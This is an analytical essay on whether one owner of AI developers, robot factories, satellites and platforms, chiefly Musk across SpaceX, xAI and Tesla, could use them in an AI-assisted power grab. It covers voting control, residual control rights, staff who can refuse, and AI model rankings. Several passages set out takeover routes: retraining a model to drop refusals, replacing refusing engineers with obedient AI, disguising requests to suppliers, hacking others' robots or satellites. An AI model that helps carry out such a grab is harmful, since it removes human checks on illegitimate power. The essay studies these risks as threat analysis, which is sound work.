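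In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A large collection of factories and machines would together make all the parts for more factories and machines, rather than a single robot copying itself. The third stage, by far the most speculative, is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things, such as bacteria, can reproduce faster than big ones.

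Forethought expects all this to begin later than an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and to go more slowly at first. Office work is easier to automate than manual work because it leaves plenty of records to learn from, whereas somebody has to pay for every hour of robot data. AI software also doubles in efficiency roughly every year or less, compared with every one to four years for robots. And a company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

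Forethought makes two estimates of how quickly robots could double their own number at first. Both are for robots that move as well as people do and have unlimited AI to control them.

- American manufacturing produces goods worth about half the value of its own buildings and equipment each year. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
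- A robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night could do $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in about five months. New factories cost more to build than old ones cost to rent, which stretches the time to between one and two years. Savings on human planners and engineers bring it back to about a year.

The slowest growth rate in the table above, a doubling every year, is slower than the current growth in humanoid production. But Forethought counts the whole stock of robots and machinery, including everything needed to make their parts, while today's humanoid makers can buy parts from an economy that people run.

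The pace would then pick up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought thinks the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months, so there would be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years. Physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration. Forethought uses animal populations as a guide to the fastest pace that complicated machines might reach. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

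The arithmetic is sound, but it starts from robots that nobody has yet. The last doubling of the world's robot population took six years. Every part of the system, including the mines that supply the metal, would also have to be automated, or the slowest human job would limit how fast production could grow. A chief executive could order a robot workforce to make an army only once the second stage was well under way and he no longer needed employees.

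The first stage might matter sooner because it requires only AI and willing workers. Tesla could reorganise its own factories this way, but its employees could still quit or talk to a journalist, so the change would help Tesla make money more than it would help anyone carry out a plot.

### How much of a head start do Tesla's factories give?

Tesla's recent conversion of a car line at Fremont shows how much time an existing factory can save. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May 2026, workers removed the old equipment in 46 days, and Tesla announced the first production robots on 21 October. The conversion took about five and a half months. A new factory in the West usually takes two years or more, so a frontier developer that had to build one would probably be at least a year and a half behind by the time the factory opened.

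An AI developer could refit an existing factory instead of building a new one. Western carmakers have factories that they don't fully use, and Denain and Rivière think a company can refit one in 6 to 10 months. A developer with enough money could buy an old plant and a robot maker, and would then be less than a year behind Tesla in having a factory. In China, where a new factory can be built in 6 to 9 months, Tesla has almost no lead.

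Raising output after the conversion is harder than the conversion itself. Even with most of the equipment installed, Musk needs at least another year to reach his weekly target, and at the December meeting he admitted that making Optimus at scale was much harder than making prototypes (MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*). Tesla's engineers have already made some of the mistakes that a newcomer would have to make. The company has also invented a way of cutting certain gears that Musk says is more than ten times as efficient as existing methods, and it can afford more mistakes because it ended September with $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments (苏).

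The factories and the experience probably give a lead of one to two years over a Western AI developer that has neither, but little or no advantage over AgiBot or Unitree, which already sell thousands of robots. The lead over Western rivals also depends on when a much better robot model appears. If one appeared in 2028, a company with a working line could start making capable robots at once, while its rivals were still ordering equipment, but by 2035 those rivals would have had time to catch up. If the robot that finally works needs a very different body or hand, Tesla will have to replace part of its newly installed line.

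## Can one person or group direct all the holdings together?

Elon Musk is chief executive of both SpaceX and Tesla, but he has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX and only about 20% at Tesla. Since SpaceX owns xAI, X and Starlink, he can direct those three together. To direct Tesla's cars, robots and factories as well, he needs the cooperation of Tesla's directors, who owe duties to its other shareholders.

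### What a controller can order

Laws and contracts settle some uses of an asset in advance. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that owning an asset means having the right to decide all its other uses, which they called residual control rights. These rights would matter a great deal in a power grab, because contracts rarely cover what should happen to a satellite or a robot during a coup.

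A parent company has these rights over its subsidiaries' assets, but a minority investor or a customer doesn't. In May 2026, for example, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, including about 325,000 Nvidia chips. According to SpaceX's June filing, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, so Musk can't lawfully tell his staff to copy Claude. But after the first three months either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX could then use the chips for Grok.

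A chief executive of two separate companies can give orders at both, but each order has to serve the company that carries it out. Musk can tell Tesla's engineers to improve Tesla's robots. If he tells them to spend a month on SpaceX's software and SpaceX doesn't pay for the work, Tesla's other shareholders bear the cost and have grounds to sue.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX and Tesla

| | SpaceX | Tesla |
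|---|---|---|
| Votes per share | Ten for Class B, one for Class A | One |
| Musk's share of the votes | 82.4% just after the listing | About 20%, counting options he could exercise |
| Pay shares he hasn't earned yet | He votes 1.3 billion of them | Tesla's secretary votes 424 million of them in proportion to everyone else's votes |
| Who can remove him as chief executive | Class B shareholders, and he holds 91.6% of Class B | The board, which all shareholders elect |

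Published figures for Musk's share of SpaceX votes differ slightly. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* gives 85.1%, a figure from before the listing, and Morningstar's *What happens if Tesla and SpaceX merge?* estimates 84%. The June filing gives 82.4%, based on Musk's 849 million one-vote shares and 5.22 billion ten-vote shares, which carried 53.0 billion of the 64.3 billion votes. About 13 billion of his votes come from shares he hasn't earned. Without them he would still have 78%.

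SpaceX can fire Musk only if he votes against himself, as fund overseers pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). His Class B shares would let him choose most of the directors even if his share of all the votes fell below half. These shares carry ten votes each and have no expiry date, as CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, complained to the company. They lose their extra votes if he sells them to an ordinary buyer.

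Shareholders who dislike a decision will also find it hard to sue. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* explains that Texas law lets SpaceX block suits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of its stock, or about 390 million shares worth roughly $52 billion at late November's price. Alphabet owns enough to meet that threshold alone, but few other outside investors do. SpaceX's bylaws also require disputes to go to arbitration and bar class actions.

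Musk has fewer votes at Tesla than the commonly cited 20% stake suggests. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A* shows that at the end of 2025 he held 413 million shares, about 13% of the total, excluding restricted pay shares. The rest of the 20% was 304 million shares that he could get by exercising options, and he can't vote those shares until he does.

In practice, Musk usually wins shareholder votes anyway. At the December 2026 meeting, shareholders re-elected him and two other directors over the objections of CalPERS, America's largest public pension fund, which said the other two weren't independent enough of Musk (The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting*). Robyn Denholm, the chair, also won, although the two main firms that advise funds on how to vote had opposed her. A large minority shareholder can run a company this way for years, but only while enough of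 the other shareholders trust him.

### How many votes would a merger give him?

Dan Levy of Barclays estimated in October that if SpaceX bought Tesla, Musk would own 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts his share of the votes at about 74%, which he calls "rough math". Both assume that SpaceX's shares with ten votes each would survive the merger, so their estimates should be closer.

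To check this using the filings, suppose SpaceX pays three one-vote shares for each Tesla share, roughly the ratio of their market prices in late November.

1. SpaceX issues about 11.3 billion new shares, which raises the total number of votes from 64.3 billion to 75.6 billion.
2. Musk receives a fifth of the new shares, which raises his own votes from 53.0 billion to 55.3 billion.
3. He therefore has 73% of the votes.

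If SpaceX paid a 20% premium, he would have about 72%. Parekh gets a slightly higher figure, mainly because he starts from 84% at SpaceX instead of 82.4%.

Levy's 56% is much harder to reproduce. If the new shares carried one vote each, SpaceX would have to issue 12 or 13 of them for each Tesla share to reduce Musk's voting power to 56%, and he would then own about 26% of the company instead of 37%. Levy may have averaged Musk's voting power at the two companies, weighted by their market values. That method gives 56% with the values the Los Angeles Times gave a week after Levy's note, $2.15 trillion for SpaceX and $1.53 trillion for Tesla. But it is correct only if the new shares carry about five votes each, the average for SpaceX's existing shares. SpaceX could offer Tesla's shareholders such shares as a concession, but there is no public sign that it will.

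The higher estimate therefore looks more accurate, at least for the simplest kind of deal. Musk would have a majority under either estimate, but the difference could matter for mergers and charter amendments, which Texas law requires two-thirds of the vote to approve unless a company's charter sets a lower threshold. With 73%, he could approve them without other shareholders' votes.

The committees could also choose an arrangement short of a merger. IBTimes Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger* mentions licensing, joint ventures and supply agreements. Any of these might let SpaceX use Tesla's robots, but Tesla would keep the right to decide anything the contract didn't cover.

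### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet and Meta each have a single board that already oversees all their main businesses, so neither needs a merger to direct them together. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes and is its chairman and chief executive. His position is the closest to Musk's at SpaceX, although he controls few robots, vehicles or satellites.

At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes, and Sundar Pichai runs the company. An improper order would need the cooperation of at least two of these three people, and probably all three to stay secret. This division of control is an important safeguard because Alphabet owns a wider range of useful assets than Meta, but it depends on the founders disagreeing about such an order.

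### The "robot army"

On Tesla's results call in October 2025, Musk said his main concern about his voting power was what would happen if he built "this enormous robot army". IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction* reports that he asked, "can I just be ousted at some point in the future?" He said he wanted a strong influence over the robots, though not control, and wouldn't be comfortable building them without that influence.

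He was campaigning for a pay plan at the time. In January 2024 he had written on X that he would rather develop AI and robots outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. Two weeks after the October call, Tesla's shareholders approved an award of up to 424 million shares, which the proxy advisers had told them to reject. The award depends on Tesla's market value and on goals such as delivering a million robots. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger* reports that Tesla's board estimated that earning all of it would give Musk about 29% of the votes.

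The remark is poor evidence of a political plan. Musk often uses "army" to mean a large number of robots, and he was complaining about investors who might fire him. But it is hard to treat control of the robots as a minor detail of his pay, because he was asking for voting power rather than money and gave that control as his reason.

In July 2025 Musk said he wanted enough control of Tesla to keep it on a good course, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". Tesla's shareholders can still remove him, but SpaceX's can't, so a merger on SpaceX's terms would put Tesla's robots in a company where he has more control than he said he wanted. The merger would also remove the requirement to build a million robots from his pay plan, which drops its operating goals if another company buys Tesla. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert at the University of Delaware, calls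 the pay award a distraction from "the real story, which is complete control".

### What already moves between the companies

Tesla received $430.1 million from xAI in 2025, mostly for Megapacks, its container-sized batteries. The Megapacks cost Tesla $285 million, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). Tesla therefore kept about a third of the price as gross profit, which suggests an ordinary sale rather than a gift to xAI. SpaceX paid Tesla another $143.3 million, mainly for vehicles at normal prices. Sales to the two companies made up well under 1% of Tesla's revenue.

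Tesla's board put $2 billion into xAI in January 2026, even though the idea had failed to win a majority in an advisory shareholder vote in November 2025. More shareholders had supported it than opposed it, but many had abstained, which left it short of a majority.

The companies are also starting to build a joint chip plant, Terafab. Musk told shareholders in December that early construction had begun at Gibbons Creek in Texas, and that the plant would supply chips for robots and self-driving cars (MarketBeat). Once both companies depend on it, separating them will be expensive even if the merger fails.

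Musk has also moved resources less formally. In June 2024, CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that he had told Nvidia to send X and xAI 12,000 AI chips originally meant for Tesla. This delayed Tesla's delivery by months. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips, so they would have sat in a warehouse. He may be right, but an independent chief executive of Tesla would probably have asked xAI for something in return.

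Engineers have also moved between Musk's companies. More than 50 Tesla employees went to help at Twitter after Musk bought it in 2022, and he later testified that they had volunteered and that the work was brief. When a Tesla AI engineer joined xAI in 2024, Musk said the man would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. xAI also trained Grok on posts from X while the two were still separate companies. Less is known about whether xAI has used Tesla's driving video.

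In June 2024 a pension fund and two other Tesla shareholders sued Musk and the directors in Delaware, arguing that he had founded xAI to compete with Tesla and had taken its engineers and chips. Such a suit would be harder to bring now, because Tesla has since moved its legal home to Texas and adopted its own 3% ownership threshold for these suits, a stake worth about $45 billion at late November's share price. Under the old rules, a shareholder with nine shares challenged Musk's 2018 pay package and won, though an appeal court restored the package in late 2025.

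### Directors

Suppose Musk wants to send 5,000 Optimus robots to SpaceX's launch site. Tesla's audit committee has to approve any deal over $120,000 in which he has a material interest. It considers whether an unrelated buyer would get similar terms, and it could reject the deal. If the companies merged, the robots would be moving between departments of the same company, and Musk wouldn't need the committee's approval.

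The committee's independence depends on who its members are. The Wall Street Journal found in 2024 that Tesla's directors, not counting Musk, had made more than $650 million by selling shares from their options, and that several had invested with him or gone on holiday with him (Mint's *The Money and Drugs That Tie Elon Musk to Some Tesla Directors*). Ira Ehrenpreis, who leads the committee that sets Musk's pay at Tesla, joined SpaceX's board in February 2026. He isn't among the five directors negotiating the merger, which removes one obvious conflict.

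In these reviews, even honest directors are there only to protect shareholders' money. If SpaceX offered a good price for the robots, the committee might see no reason to ask what the robots were for.

The courts are also slow. Tesla bought SolarCity, which Musk chaired, in 2016, and his legal victory over the shareholders who objected became final only in 2023. Lawsuits can deter a chief executive who expects to still be in business years later, but are much less likely to deter someone who expects to control the government by then.

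### Staff

Employees can act faster than courts. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire. The clearest case is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board used its full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

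That episode is usually described as a case of a weak board. It also shows that legal control of an AI company can give little power without the support of its staff, who may side with the chief executive against the people meant to restrain him.

Musk's companies give less reason to expect that employees would refuse an order. Starlink's engineers carried out his order to cut coverage in Ukraine, and Twitter's staff boosted his posts. After he bought Twitter, he reduced its workforce from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, and the site kept running. Employees who stay through layoffs like that are probably more willing than average to do what he asks, or less able to find another job.

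### Customers

Customers own the cars and robots they buy, so Musk has no legal right to use them, but he may still have the technical ability. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, Tesla remotely unlocked extra battery range in some customers' cars so that they could drive further. Tesla could have used the same connection to reduce the range.

Customers can protect themselves by disconnecting a machine, but they would have to know that something was wrong. A factory with its own engineers could run its Optimus robots on a private network and test each update before installing it, but a family with one robot is unlikely to do so. This protection is much stronger for large companies and armies than for households, and it doesn't exist for machines that Tesla keeps, such as most of its Cybercabs.

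### Would AI replace the people who can refuse?

As Forethought argues, a leader could use AI to replace people who might refuse his orders, but only if the AI obeys. Developers train their models to refuse some harmful requests, so a model that runs a satellite network might refuse to help with a coup. But someone who owns both the network and the AI developer can order the model retrained. At SpaceX, the people who train Grok work for Musk, so the power to refuse would move from the engineers who run the satellites to the smaller group who train and test the AI. That could be an improvement if the group is honest and outsiders can inspect its work, because an AI system can keep a complete record of its instructions. If not, no engineers would be left to refuse a harmful order.

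AI would remove this check first from work done by a few people at computers, and last from work in which thousands of people handle physical objects.

| Asset | Who has to carry out an unusual order today | What would show that AI had replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink | A few network engineers | AI can restrict coverage without an engineer's approval |
| X's feed and Grok | A few engineers | AI writes and releases ranking changes that no employee reviews |
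| Robotaxis | Software engineers, remote helpers and depot workers | Cars run for weeks without remote help or human repairs |
| Car and robot factories | Thousands of workers, plus suppliers | Output grows while the production workforce shrinks towards zero |

This is still a long way off in the factories, because Tesla's robots do little useful work. A reader who thinks capable robots are decades away can reasonably set aside Forethought's claim about the factories, but not about Starlink, where staff were only a weak check even without AI.

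Falling headcount alone is a poor warning sign, since Twitter lost four-fifths of its staff before AI could replace many of them. It would be more useful to know who can approve a change to a live system, and whether the AI accepts an instruction from the chief executive that breaks company policy, but companies rarely publish either. Macrohard would be the most direct test if it works, because it would have no employees who could refuse an instruction.

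## Do the owners of these assets have the best AI, and could others do without owning them?

The worry about cross-holdings is that one person could lead in AI and also have the machines and audience to exploit that lead. In early December 2026 nobody clearly had both. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model but owns almost none of these assets. Elon Musk controls many of them, but his Grok models had fallen well behind. Google came closest to having both.

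### Who has the best models?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Version 5, introduced on 27 October, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, so developers can't easily train a model on the answers.

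The top three scores below are from November and use version 5. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Anthropic's score, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the other two. For xAI and Meta there is only an upper limit. When version 5 launched, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models and Google came next with 50, so no tested xAI or Meta model scored above 50.

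| Developer | Leading model | Score | Main assets under the same control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | A device company with nothing on sale |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | YouTube, Android, Waymo |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50 or less in October | X, Starlink, rockets |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 50 or less in October | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |

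The main change since September is that Google is competing for first place again. At the end of that month, its Gemini 4 Argon drew level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On version 5, Argon was seven points behind Astra. Google then released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users, and the model took first place on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic overtook it about two weeks later.

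A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of a real lead. The ranking also depends on the effort setting. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi points out that Fable 5.2 leads only at maximum effort and that one setting lower it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62.

Other tests have different winners. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields that include cybersecurity, chip design and AI research. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose these fields because they think AI will matter most in them. Several of these fields would also matter in a power grab.

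On Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, Google had the top three models in late November and Meta came fourth, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The differences are small. Carbon's 25-point lead over Fable 5.2 means people would prefer Carbon's answer about 54% of the time. For a developer that wants to influence the public, being pleasant to talk to may matter more than a good score in physics, and by that standard Meta is hardly behind.

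xAI and Meta also do better at office work than their overall positions suggest. Grok 4.7 and Muse Wonder both beat Carbon on a private test of long office tasks, which resemble the work of civil servants more closely than research physics does.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell robots, but their models are good at planning robot tasks. In a new robotics test by Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 75. The tasks are basic, and planning a job is much easier than controlling a robot's hand. Google has separate models for control, and PYMNTS reports that one of them sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

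Public rankings also leave out some of the models that would matter most in a power grab. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 in a similar way, but the two companies' own leaders don't face these restrictions.

### Does the owner need the very best AI?

Whether an owner needs the best AI depends on what the AI is for. An owner who wants AI to run a satellite network without engineers needs a model that can do the engineers' work. If the best model can do that today, one that is four months behind can probably do it four months from now, so xAI doesn't need the best model for this purpose.

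Hacking an army or designing better weapons is different, because the defenders can use AI too. A model that would have beaten every defence in July may be useless in November against defenders with a better model. An owner whose AI is behind would struggle at both tasks, even if he has many satellites.

Even a large gap can close quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the best three models on the index came from three companies and were within three points of each other. Grok 4.5 was some way behind them. A month later, Grok 4.6 had caught up with OpenAI's best model and was two points behind Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). By late October xAI was at least eight points behind again, although the change of version may explain part of that gap.

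Musk's predictions are a poor guide. In August he said Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" (Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026)), but on version 5 it hasn't. In November he conceded that Grok 4.8, which xAI was still training, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but he expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)). If he is right this time, xAI is about four months behind Opus 5.5, which Anthropic has already improved on.

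Musk's other businesses are helping to develop Grok. Starlink engineers contributed to new training software, and Tesla engineers who had worked on the Macrohard project, also called Digital Optimus, reportedly moved to Grok. If Grok 5 takes the lead, Musk will have the best AI, a social platform and the largest satellite network, but he will still need Tesla for the robots.

Buying a leading AI developer would be faster. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the price of its November listing. SpaceX would have to issue about 8.3 billion shares at $133 each to buy it without paying a premium. If the new shares carried one vote each, Musk would keep control of SpaceX with 73% of the votes. But Anthropic's founders control most of its votes and would have to agree, and competition authorities would probably object. The people who build Claude could also resign, as OpenAI's staff threatened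 to do in 2023, leaving SpaceX with a model that would soon be out of date.

### Renting computers to rivals

SpaceX has so far chosen to sell computing power to its competitors. In August 2026 Musk renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a November New York Times report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Grok 4.6 caught up with OpenAI that same month, so Musk seems to have been more pessimistic than the rankings warranted.

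| Customer | Monthly payment in filings or at announcement | Monthly payment reported in November | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | $3.1 billion | May 2029 |
| Google | $920 million | $800 million | June 2029 |
| Reflection AI, a smaller American developer | $150 million | No later figure | End of 2029 |

*SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) gives the Reflection AI figures. Anthropic's deal had a maximum value of $84.5 billion in September, according to its listing documents as reported in *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (凤凰网, 2026), and $120.5 billion by November. If the later monthly figures are right, the three customers together pay about $49 billion a year, more than two and a half times SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

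The first site that Anthropic rented, Colossus 1 in Memphis, seems to have been a poor fit for xAI. Bloomberg found that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres (Constantin, 2026, in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that mixed chips are awkward for training large models but work well enough for answering users' questions, which was what Anthropic needed. The rentals don't mean that Musk has given up on Grok, because SpaceX is keeping much of the newer Colossus 2 for it and plans to have more than a million chips running there by the end of the year.

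They do help his rivals. Anthropic used the extra capacity to relax the limits on customers' Claude usage. In exchange, SpaceX gets money for chips, robots or anything else, and some leverage over Anthropic, since either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Musk's attitude to the company can change fast. In February he wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization", and in May, after a week of meetings, he said its staff had impressed him (Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*).

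Musk's leverage has limits. If he ended the deal, he would lose about $37 billion a year, and Anthropic would still have its models and its computers at Amazon and Google, though it would have to ration Claude again for a while. A person who expected to control the government within weeks might not care about the lost revenue, but three months' notice would be too slow for him, so he would have to break the contract and switch the machines off.

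### What an owner can do that a customer can't

If a leading developer can rent a rival's data centre, perhaps it could also rent satellites and robots without needing to own them. Grossman and Hart's 1986 paper, "The Costs and Benefits of Ownership", explains when renting falls short. The owner keeps the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

One of their examples is insurance. In some firms the agent owns the client list, and in others the company does. If the agent owns it, the company can't contact those clients without the agent's permission, even if the contract doesn't cover this.

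Suppose an AI developer rents capacity from a satellite operator. The developer later wants its delivery robots to have priority over the satellites' other traffic, which the contract doesn't cover. Priority is worth $100 million to the developer and would cost the operator $20 million in lost business, so the two companies together would gain $80 million.

- If the companies are separate, the operator can refuse, so they negotiate. If they split the gain equally, the developer pays $60 million and each company ends up $40 million better off.
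- If the developer owns the operator, it gives the order, bears the $20 million cost and keeps the whole $80 million.

The robots get priority whether the developer owns the satellites or is only a customer. Ownership changes only how the money is divided, but that division affects what companies are willing to build beforehand. If the developer first had to spend $50 million designing its robots around these satellites, it would lose $10 million as a customer and make $30 million as an owner. But ownership also gives the people who run the satellites less reason to improve them, because somebody else keeps the profit.

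Now suppose the developer's chief executive is attempting a coup and wants the operator to disconnect an army unit that is loyal to the government. The contract doesn't cover this either. The operator's managers could go to prison for helping him, and many would be horrified by the request. They may refuse at any price, and one of them would probably call the police. An owner could dismiss them instead of persuading them, and give the order to the engineers. Ownership mostly determines who gets the profit in ordinary business, but here it could determine whether the unit is disconnected at all.

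The theory is about assets, though, and companies can't own engineers. Engineers can refuse an owner's request as easily as a customer's, at least until AI does their work.

A supplier also can't refuse a use it doesn't know about. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, using a system that had been running since 2022. A developer planning a coup could similarly disguise its request, for instance by paying months in advance for priority on several thousand terminals.

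The supplier's refusal offers even less protection when customers can buy the machines outright. Anyone who buys 5,000 robots from Unitree has most of the residual control rights over them, and the manufacturer keeps only the control it has through software updates. A developer can therefore own robots without owning a robot maker. Networks and platforms are different because the seller keeps running them. Buying advertisements on X, for example, doesn't let a developer set the weights in X's ranking formula. So Musk's ownership of Starlink and X gives him a bigger advantage than his influence over Tesla's robots does.

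SpaceX could pay for Claude or GPT and get a better model than Grok, but Anthropic or OpenAI could refuse to let their models help with a coup, and SpaceX couldn't retrain them. For an improper purpose, a slightly worse model under the owner's control may be more useful than the best model on someone else's terms, so xAI's low ranking is less reassuring than it looks.

### Could a leader get these assets anyway?

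Some people think that a developer with a big enough lead in AI wouldn't need to own these assets beforehand. It could buy what it lacked with profits from selling AI services, hire people to do physical work under AI direction, or persuade the owners of satellites and robots to cooperate, perhaps by offering them access to AI that nobody else has. On this view, the leader in AI eventually wins, and already owning the assets only saves a company some time.

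Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is good evidence for this. A large data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build. Anthropic lacked one, but on 6 May it announced that by the end of the month it would have more than 300 megawatts of capacity from a competitor whose owner had recently attacked it. It didn't need a cross-holding, because demand for its product gave it the money to pay. Google's models on the Mercedes lines are a smaller example of a developer putting its AI into machines it doesn't own.

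Anthropic also plans to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over the next ten years. The same money would buy about 5 million robots at $100,000 each, so a developer like this can afford physical assets.

But all these deals had ordinary commercial purposes. SpaceX agreed because running Claude is legal and profitable, and Mercedes can remove Google's software if it causes problems. Neither deal shows that a supplier would help with something illegal. A developer also can't buy 5 million robots that nobody has made, and factories take time to expand. A developer far ahead in AI might speed this up with better engineering, but it would still have to wait for machine tools, permits and launches.

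A developer with the best cyber model might take over other people's robots or satellites by hacking them, the only route that needs neither money nor the owners' consent. A model that can find flaws in Firefox could not necessarily do this, because a satellite operator can monitor its network and shut out an intruder. If hacking did work, already owning these assets would matter far less.

### How long would the lead have to last?

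As Teece's argument suggests, much of the disagreement is about time. The times below are rough estimates. The robot figures are based on the sales and factory conversions described earlier, and the satellite figure on the seven years SpaceX took to build Starlink to its present size.

| What the developer lacks | Time to get it | Three-month lead | One-year lead | Three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
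| Extra computing power | Weeks, if somebody has chips to rent | Long enough | Long enough | Long enough |
| A few thousand robots | Several months | Probably too short | Long enough | Long enough |
| A robot factory at high output | About two years | Too short | Too short | Long enough |
| A satellite network as big as Starlink | Five years or more | Too short | Too short | Too short |

Today's holdings will be decisive only if leads in AI last months rather than years and the owner of the assets is at or near the front at some point. For the holdings not to matter, a company without them would need a lead of several years, or AI so far ahead that it can build in months what now takes years. Suppliers would also have to keep selling to a company that is visibly pulling away from everyone else, and governments would have to allow the sales.

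Recent leads have been short. Google held first place for about two weeks, and three companies are now within five points of each other. This favours the view that existing holdings matter. But harder tests can reveal bigger gaps. The best open model (one that anyone can download and run, now or once its developer releases it) was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index, but 12 points behind at the launch of version 5. Also, if AI takes over AI research, as Forethought expects, a lead of a few weeks could become impossible to close.

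Even with a three-year lead, a developer that had to buy these assets would attract more attention than one that already owned them. If Anthropic suddenly bought a satellite company and 50,000 robots, reporters and regulators would want to know why, but they are used to Musk launching satellites.
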